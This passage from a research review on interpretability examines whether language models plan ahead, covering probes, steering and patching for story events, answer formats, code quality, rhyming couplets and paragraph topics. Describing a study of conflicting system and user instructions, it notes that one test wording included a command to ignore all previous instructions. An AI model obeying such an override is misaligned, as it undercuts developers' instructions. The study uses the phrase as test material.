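At a high strength, adding the direction raised the average share of events that changed a relationship by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At twice that strength, the changes were 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories with the added direction had no recognisable events. A random direction also lowered the share, but by less than subtracting the original direction did. In a smaller pilot with Gemma 4 31B, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share at the higher strengths, and most of the text became incoherent, even though the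 probe had predicted Gemma's next events well.

The researchers changed the activations at every token, so the result could reflect a general push towards writing about relationships. As Jung and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that information at the end of one event determines the next.

No one seems to have built probes yet for larger choices, such as a story's ending or the culprit in a mystery. Two studies have measured how well a reader model can guess these from the text alone. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a model predicts the ending 100 times after each sentence, and the score is the share of predictions that don't match the real ending. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a reader model estimates the probability that each of four suspects is the culprit in a mystery written by another model. The reader model can also be given earlier stories by the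 same writer, from which it might learn, for example, that the culprit is usually the gardener.

Such readers would make good text-only baselines for a probe on the writer's activations. The version with earlier stories is fairer, because a probe also learns the writer's habits from its training data. Tests would be most informative where the reader does badly. If a probe could predict the culprit there, and most continuations sampled from the same point ended with that culprit, then the culprit would already be settled before the text revealed it to the reader.

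## Whether lists, headings, code or prose are chosen in advance

A request usually leaves the layout of the answer open. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle may get a numbered list, three paragraphs or headed sections. No published study seems to have tested whether activations predict the layout when the request doesn't mention one. Researchers have studied prompts that ask for one format and prompts that ask for two incompatible formats. They found information about the outcome at the last prompt token, but the instructions themselves could explain much of it.

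If a user asks for bullet points, the format is already in the prompt, and a probe can only show that this information reached the token under study. If the developer asks for bullets and the user asks for a numbered list, both formats are in the prompt, and a probe has to predict which one the model will use. A probe comes closest to predicting a choice by the model when the request doesn't specify a format, though even then the wording of the question may make one layout much more likely.

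In each of these cases, a probe at the last prompt token may predict only the opening mark of a list, heading or code block.

### Formats that the user requests

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, measured what a format instruction adds to the last prompt token. They paired prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with versions that also asked for JSON, a format for structured data that puts named fields inside curly brackets. If $x_{i,l}$ and $x_{i,l}^+$ are the activations at layer $l$ without and with the instruction, the vector for that instruction is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

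$$v_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( x_{i,l}^{+} - x_{i,l} \right)$$

They then added a scaled version of the vector at every token in one layer while the model answered prompts with no format instruction. They used the chat versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. The share of answers in the desired format rose from about 10 to about 30 per cent. The formats included lists, JSON, lowercase text and answers in particular languages. When the prompt contained the instruction, adding the vector still helped in two of the four models.

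The vectors can cause a format, but they may do it one token at a time. Stolfo and colleagues projected each vector directly onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more likely. For bullet lists, these were mostly asterisks and bullet characters, and for JSON, opening brackets and the word "JSON". A vector that is present at every token could produce a list just by making a bullet more likely whenever a new line starts.

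They also made vectors from instructions to avoid a certain word, but adding these vectors made the word more likely. To suppress the word, they had to subtract the vector for an instruction to include it. The original vectors apparently encoded the word mentioned in the prompt more strongly than the instruction to avoid it. A vector for "use bullet points" may also partly encode the request itself.

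*SAIF* (2025) finds and steers the features behind instruction following using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) includes a test in which the model must solve a GSM8K problem and return the working and the answer as two JSON fields. The steering applies to the format instruction but not to the problem. This is a sensible way to strengthen a request, but it can't show whether the model has prepared the layout of its answer.

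Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found a direction in the activations on the prompt that predicted whether the answer would comply with its instruction. The predictions generalized to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, so a direction learned from another type may not predict compliance with format instructions. Moving the activations along this direction improved compliance more than random changes did. The direction was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction was.

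Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, similarly tested two specific formats, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to answer questions either in exactly three bullet points or as JSON with certain fields. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether it would succeed, but gave a prediction only when the probe's confidence was high. For JSON, the harder case, the probe made predictions for at least 8 per cent of questions in two of the three question sets, and for none in the third. When it did make a prediction, it was right at least 84 per cent of the time.

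These labels mix several things. An answer with four bullets fails the test, and so does one written as a paragraph, even though the first is a list. Some questions are also harder to answer in exactly three points, and a reader could often tell this from the question.

### Two instructions that conflict

Conflicting instructions are more informative because the prompt names both formats. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put one instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the conversation, and an incompatible one in the user's message. They wrote 41 such pairs, several of them about layout, and used fixed programs to decide which instruction each answer had followed.

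| Formats in conflict | How the program classified the answer |
|---|---|
| Bulleted or numbered list | Counted lines of each kind, with bullets under numbered headings treated as numbered |
| JSON or Markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and lists) | JSON if it parsed as valid JSON, Markdown if it had Markdown features and was not JSON |
| JSON or plain English | Checked whether the entire answer parsed as a JSON object |
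| Numbered sections or flowing prose | Sections if at least two lines started with a section number, prose if none did |

The researchers inspected samples of the answers and revised 19 of the 41 programs as a result. They tested each pair both ways round, with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording. One wording included a command to ignore all previous instructions.

The study tested eight chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. When given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94 per cent of the time on average. A requested format is therefore nearly fixed before the answer begins. When two instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 96 per cent in the most compliant model.

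#### What the probes predicted

The main experiment used linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the answer would follow the system or the user. The data had equal numbers of each outcome. The best of three linear methods reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) of 0.97 at layer 26 of 32. Logistic regression reached 0.92 at layer 20, and the simplest method, which uses the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, reached 0.81 at layer 14.

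All of these scores pool many kinds of conflict, from layout to tone and language. The paper's text gives no separate accuracy for conflicts between bulleted and numbered lists, JSON and Markdown, or JSON and plain English, so accuracy on any of these pairs could be much lower even if the pooled score is high.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used no activations, only the pair, its arrangement and the two styles of wording. It reached 0.80, which is 17 percentage points below the best probe. But this classifier adds up a separate effect for each fact, so it misses some simple patterns. For example, if Llama tends to produce numbered lists whichever prompt requests them, it will follow the system prompt when that prompt requests numbers but not when it requests bullets. The classifier can't represent this, because it treats swapping the two instructions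 as having the same effect in every pair. It also has no information about which of the 50 tasks the user set. A classifier given the full prompt could close some of the gap.

Only the result for Llama clearly comes from before the answer, so the results for two other models are less relevant to whether the format is chosen in advance. The best score for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.951, came from the last generated token, when the answer had already been written. The best score for gpt-oss-20b, 0.930, came from the first generated token.

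In those two models, probes trained and tested within a single category of instruction did much worse, with average scores of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for gpt-oss. Smaller training sets may explain this. The pooled probes may also gain accuracy by identifying the kind of conflict and predicting its usual outcome. Probes trained on one category and tested on another averaged only 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss, where chance is 0.50. Heo and colleagues also failed to predict compliance on new types of instruction.

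The results may also reflect next-token prediction rather than preparation. One pair differs only in whether the answer begins with "Hello" or "Greetings", and a JSON answer normally begins with a bracket. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by scoring the list pairs only on answers that open with a sentence of prose.

#### What steering changed

To test causation, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on four pairs of alternatives: bulleted or numbered lists, JSON or plain English, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe on each pair at layer 12, averaged the four directions and added the result during generation. With broken text such as endless repetition excluded, steering raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530.

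Steering had a large effect on lists. When the system prompt asked for bullets and the user asked for numbers, 97 per cent of the steered answers followed the system prompt. When the requests were swapped, more than 65 per cent did. The same vector produced bullets in one case and numbers in the other so, unlike Stolfo and colleagues' bullet vector, it seems to change which instruction the model follows rather than favour a particular layout.

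Steering between JSON and plain English worked in only one direction. When the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, 85 per cent of steered answers counted as plain English. When the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain English, steering hardly ever produced JSON, even though the paper's opening diagram illustrates this case.

The 85 per cent figure may be too high, because the check apparently counts anything that isn't a valid JSON object as plain English. An answer with a stray sentence before its JSON could therefore be counted as plain English. The paper reports a similar flaw in its tense check, which counted future-tense answers as present tense because they had no past-tense verbs.

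High probe accuracy was a poor predictor of which direction would work. The direction that best separated the two outcomes at layer 12 raised the share only to 0.156. The direction from the JSON pair alone, tested on all four pairs at a slightly lower strength, lowered it to 0.113. Because the steering continued while the model wrote, even the successful vector doesn't show that the format was already settled at the last prompt token.

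### Properties of code before the code exists

A prompt can also fix the type of a block, such as code, while leaving its contents open. In *PreMaQ*, Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave 2,695 Python tasks to DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3.5 27B, and trained small neural networks to predict the quality of each generated program from the activations at the last prompt token.

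One of their measures, the code smell score, starts at 10 and falls with the number of faults that an automatic checker finds per statement. The other, the maintainability index, is

$$\mathrm{MI} = \max\left(0,\ 100 \times \frac{171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,C - 16.2\ln L}{171}\right)$$

where $V$ reflects the size and vocabulary of the program, $C$ the complexity of its branching and $L$ its number of lines.

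On new tasks from the same benchmark, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the code smell score and 0.65 with the maintainability index. When the researchers trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the averages fell to 0.22 and 0.52.

The maintainability index depends heavily on length. By the formula, doubling the number of lines lowers it by about 6.6 points through $L$ alone, while one more unit of branching complexity lowers it by about 0.13. A network could therefore predict the index fairly well just by estimating the program's length, and harder tasks tend to need longer programs. The code smell score corrects for length and was the measure that transferred poorly between benchmarks.

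Wakamatsu and colleagues also compared activations with the text of the prompt as a way to pick the model that would write the best code for each task. They included only models whose code was correct. Predictions from the activations achieved 59.5 per cent of the possible improvement over a random pick. Predictions from a small text-embedding model, which used only the prompt, achieved 49.6 per cent, and combining the two gave 60.7 per cent.

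This is reasonable evidence that the last prompt token holds some information about the code to come, though most of that information's practical value was available from the prompt. It is not evidence about the decision to write code, because every task asked for a program. To study that decision, researchers would need requests where code is optional, such as a question about removing duplicate rows from a spreadsheet, which might get menu instructions, a formula or a script.

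### Detecting a list and predicting one

Some probes and features respond to a format already present in the text, although their names suggest that they predict it. *Modelling Trajectories: Interim Results* describes probes that classify passages as narrative, list, speech, code or explanation from the activations of Mistral 7B Instruct. The probes used the average activation over the passage itself, so any list markers were part of the input. On text generated by Mistral, they reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of up to 71 per cent. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights did worse, but the gap was surprisingly small. An untrained network can't plan, so the probes probably relied largely on surface features of the text.

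A feature that appears to mark the start of a section is just as ambiguous. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features found by sparse autoencoders, lists one at layer 10 of the original Gemma 2B that GPT-4o-mini labelled as the beginning of a new section or paragraph. The entry has no example texts to check the label against, and the feature may only mark the start of an extract. It is active on 0.869 per cent of tokens in 128-token extracts, which is close to one token per extract, and the token it promotes most, by a wide margin, is the marker that opens every text.

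A feature that predicts a new section would have to activate before the break, and more strongly when a heading follows than when ordinary prose does. It should also predict the heading better than the preceding text does.

Detecting a type of request is also different from predicting the layout of the answer. Stanford NLP's *Concept* entry for prompts that ask for lists or descriptions of items gives nine examples where the concept was most active. Three of the answers start as numbered lists and six start in prose, including the answers to "What is Mexico?" and "What is the FDIC?".

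*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* directly compares detecting a behaviour with predicting it, though for behaviours such as refusal and flattery. The researchers sampled ten completions after each sentence of a reasoning model's output and measured the share that showed the behaviour. They trained one linear probe to predict that share from activations throughout the reasoning and the answer, and an identical probe only on final answers, where the behaviour was already visible. The second probe predicted significantly less well during the reasoning, although the gap narrowed towards the end.

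That gap may be partly because the second probe was not trained on any examples from the reasoning. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a direction that detects lists will also predict them.

### A cleaner test of an unrequested format

In the houseplant example, an opening sentence comes before the list. This suggests that a test of a free choice of format should apply the probe to activations from before the opening sentence and predict what follows that sentence.

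1. Collect several thousand requests that mention no format.
2. Sample perhaps 50 answers to each.
3. Keep the answers that open with a sentence of ordinary prose, and label each by the block that follows: a list, a heading, code or more prose.
4. For each request, calculate the share of answers with each label.
5. Train a probe on the last prompt token to predict these shares, and test it on new requests.

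The probe predicts shares of answers because all the answers to one request have the same prompt representation. These shares also show how much the answers to a request vary. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* reports that, for the behaviours it studies, between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts led to more than one outcome in ten samples, depending on the model and the behaviour.

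If a sentence introduces the list, the answer doesn't start with a list marker, but its first word can still indicate the format. "Here" may begin "Here are six steps", so a list is more likely after "Here" than after "Most". Researchers can control for this by comparing the probe with a classifier that receives the model's probabilities for the first token, or by comparing only answers that start with the same word.

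The text-only comparison could use the word-frequency classifier from *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, modified to keep very common words. The original discards them, but "how" and "why" may be the best clues to whether a list will follow. Activations from a different model on the same request would make a stronger comparison, as they would for the animals in stories.

If the probe beat these baselines, researchers could run it at each token of the opening sentence to find when the format becomes predictable, then resample from the same tokens to find when it becomes fixed.

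Pochinkov and colleagues included structure in their scoring rubric but don't report those scores in the text of *ParaScopes*. The scores would also be relevant, because Llama 3.2 3B could often have continued with a heading, a list or prose. They would need to be compared with scores for text generated from one true token, since that token often reveals the format.

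## Whether information at a line break is used

Rhyming couplets give the clearest evidence on whether a model uses the information a decoder can recover from a newline. The planned item is a single word, so it is easy to check whether an intervention changed it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

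The researchers had trained a separate network to break the model's activations down into features, and they traced which features led to "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with its last word, which is evidence that the model plans backward as well as forward. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a sample of 25 poems, the next line ended with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time.

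They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their network missed some features. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce the work because the model is closed, and that the study didn't analyse the activations on the last word of the first line. That word sets the rhyme, so Haiku may have taken the rhyme sound from it as well as from the newline.

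### Criteria for planning and improvisation

A model could also write a good couplet by improvising, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Nainani and Watts proposed two criteria, based on sparse autoencoder features, to distinguish this from planning. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. When a feature $f$ at layer $l$ is active, it adds a direction $W_l[f]$ to the model's activations. The feature meets the criterion of *future-token encoding* if $y_m$ is among the few tokens that this direction promotes most.

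To test for *precursor influence*, the researchers subtract the direction from the residual stream at an earlier token $t$,

$$r_t^l \leftarrow r_t^l - \alpha W_l[f]$$

and let the model write on. The feature passes if the next token $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the text. A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes $y_m$ but matters only just before the model writes it counts as improvisation. Nainani and Watts leave a case undecided if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

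They applied the criteria to Gemma 2 2B, using the carrot couplet and 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved.

| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Carrot couplet | Improvisation |
| Instruction-tuned | 60 Python tasks | 13 planning, 11 improvisation, 36 unclassified |
| Base | The 13 planning tasks | Solved 7 |
| Base | The 11 improvisation tasks | Solved all 11 |

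A good rhyme is not evidence that a model planned it. Gemma's second line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", rhymes as well as Haiku's, but the features that promoted "habit" had no effect until the last word, where they combined with features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion ("had to grab").

In one of the Python tasks, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Features for the "1" in the sorting rule were already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the rule. When those features were suppressed, it closed the bracket without giving a rule. In another example, the earliest feature for the "2" in a formula appeared at the word "find" in the task description, in the model's first layer, where little context has been combined. It is hard to see how that feature could represent a plan for the formula. Nainani and Watts acknowledge that some features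 that pass promote one relevant token and nine unrelated ones.

The paper takes the base model's results as a sign that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. Another possible explanation is that the planning tasks are harder.

The criteria would need changes to apply to paragraphs. Researchers would have to look for a set of related words, because a topic is not a single token. Requiring the next token to change would also miss a plan for a paragraph that would open with "The" whatever its topic.

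### Probes before and after the newline

*Where's the Plan?* compares many more models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model write its own by greedy decoding. For each layer and position, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's second line, then tested it on the other 200.

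In the largest model of each family, probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at the tokens of the second line, even though the second line's tokens are closer to it. The newline probes predicted the word well from an average of eight tokens away, a distance at which such probes fail in ordinary text.

To compare model sizes, the researchers calculated the accuracy at the newline minus the accuracy at the first token of the second line, using the layer where this difference was largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. The interval was clearly above zero in the largest models in those families, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 3 had a positive difference at every size, rising from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27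 billion.

Choosing the best layer favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from. The difference can also be near zero even if the newline held information about the rhyme, because the first token of the second line may have held just as much.

A more serious limit of the comparison with general text is that it controls for distance but not for how well the preceding text predicts the later word. In a couplet, the word "fright" at the end of the first line narrows the likely endings of the next line to "night", "light" and a few dozen others. Ordinary text rarely gives such a strong clue about the word eight tokens ahead. A rhyming dictionary applied to the first line would be a fairer baseline, and it might match much of the probes' success.

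### Patching the rhyme word and the newline

To test whether the models used the information, the researchers patched activations between prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". If the line the model then wrote for the "fright" prompt rhymed with "fear", the patched token had influenced the rhyme.

The printed prompts already include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and these words are the same in both runs. The patch therefore can't work by changing how the line starts, which rules out the next-token reading. It can affect the rhyme only if later tokens attend to the patched one.

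The table shows how often the line took the donor's rhyme when the researchers patched one token at every layer. Each percentage comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

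No other model in the study exceeded 7 per cent for the newline. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had clear information about the rhyme at the newline, but changing it made almost no difference. Both models used the rhyme information at the last word of the first line instead.

Patching one layer at a time showed what Gemma 3 27B did differently. Patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. The model apparently copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline at that depth, then reads it from the newline when processing later tokens.

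The researchers traced most of the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they passed the donor's last word into the newline through only these heads, the line took the donor's rhyme 57 per cent of the time. Random sets of heads had no effect. They found the same difference between the three largest models when they used steering vectors instead of patches.

The peak of 63 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Its confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. But the difference from the other models is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

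The result is strong evidence that Gemma 3 27B uses the newline, but it doesn't show that the model has chosen a word by then. The test counts any word that rhymes with the donor's, and the five heads copy information from a word already in the text. They could be copying just the sound "-ear", so the newline may hold a summary of the previous line that also controls the next one. The Haiku experiments went further, because they changed features for particular words.

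### A second route to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with steering. To turn a line that should rhyme with "sick" into one that rhymes with "pain", they averaged the activations at one position over lines of each kind and computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

They added $s$ at that single position while the model wrote. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

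*Where's the Plan?* did not test Gemma 2, so the two studies are compatible. Size isn't the only factor, since a model with 9 billion parameters uses the newline and one with 70 billion doesn't. Pochinkov and colleagues also used Gemma 2 9B when they recovered the topic of the next paragraph from a double newline, so they may have happened to choose a model that relies on newlines more than most.

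Even the models that use the newline can also get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the newline, to that word, or to both. Blocking both prevented the model from rhyming properly, but blocking either one alone left its rhyming largely intact. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line, and these attend to both tokens.

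These results fit the patching experiments. Patching tests whether changing the information at the newline changes the rhyme, whereas blocking attention tests whether the model can rhyme without reading that information from the newline. Gemma 3 27B follows a changed newline most of the time. It can also rhyme without attending to the newline at all, so an experiment that only removed information would have missed the newline's role.

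The evidence that open models also choose the words leading up to the rhyme is mixed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might write "trick" again. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the rest of the line led towards the rhyme.

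Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They steered features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They then took the original line and the line written under steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the words of the steered line hadn't made that rhyme more likely. However, the steering was still active during this test and may have outweighed the influence of the words.

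The feature analysis suggests that the effect was weak because the models usually started the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second. The same kind of late retrieval could explain why a paragraph's topic becomes readable only at the double newline.

### What the couplets imply for paragraphs

The couplet results show that a null result in a small model may not hold for larger ones. Testing Gemma 3 only up to 12 billion parameters would have suggested that no model in the family uses information at the newline. The failure to recover a detailed outline from Llama 3.2 3B is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models prepare one. The couplets also show that a null result at one token may not hold for the whole model. Llama's 3-billion-parameter model did not use information at the newline, but it switched to the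 donor's rhyme 87 per cent of the time when the researchers patched the last word.

Even if a probe works well at the newline, the model also may not use the information at that position. In Qwen3 32B, the newline encoded the rhyme, but the model got it from the word before the newline. Similarly, a double newline could encode the next paragraph's topic while the model gets that topic from the request.

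Patching into an empty prompt removes the request, so it can't distinguish these cases. A causal test has to keep the request in place so that the two sources compete.

### A causal test for paragraphs

The requests about cleaning a house, followed by either kidney disease or monster trucks, could serve for such a test.

1. Word the two requests so that they have the same number of tokens and differ only in the second topic.
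2. Give both runs the same first paragraph, word for word.
3. Copy the activations of the double newline, at every layer, from the truck run into the kidney run. Leave the kidney request and the first paragraph as they are.
4. Start the second paragraph with the same neutral words in both runs, such as "Many people first learn about".
5. Sample a hundred continuations and count how many are about trucks, kidney disease or something else.

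Like the three fixed words in the couplets, the neutral opening ensures that the newline can influence the topic only through attention from later tokens.

If most of the continuations were about trucks, the information at the newline would outweigh the request. If they were still about kidney disease, the researchers would need to patch the topic's name in the request instead, which corresponds to patching the last word in the couplets. If this second patch changed the topic, the model would be getting the topic from the request rather than the newline. If neither patch worked alone, the topic might be stored in several places, and the researchers would have to patch the name and the newline together.

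Researchers should also block attention to the newline in an unpatched run, to see whether the model can still write about the right topic. Dozens of topic pairs would be better than the five pairs of prompts in the couplet study. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B would be the natural models to start with, along with a large Llama or Qwen model for contrast.

The animal experiment by Hanna and Ameisen comes close to this design, because it left the rest of the prompt in place. Patching changed the animal in fewer than 30 per cent of cases, and changed it to the donor's animal in fewer than 10 per cent. If the changes had been spread evenly over the other three common animals, about a third would have matched the donor's by chance. So there is little sign that the token carried information about a particular animal, although the patch worked better in Llama 3 8B than in the Qwen3 models. The recipient's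 opening sentence was still in the context and could suggest an animal by itself.

Hanna and Ameisen also note that the words before the animal were generic. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but many animals can be small and curious, so the model could produce those words without first selecting a fox. A paragraph's first sentence often depends much more on its topic, so selecting the topic early may be more useful.

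When the request names both topics, even a successful patch would show only that the newline carries the user's choice. To study the model's own choice, researchers could leave the second topic open and write two versions of the first paragraph that tend to lead the model to different subjects, such as gardening and cooking. They could then copy the newline from the cooking run into the gardening run, again with a neutral opening, and see whether the model writes about cooking.
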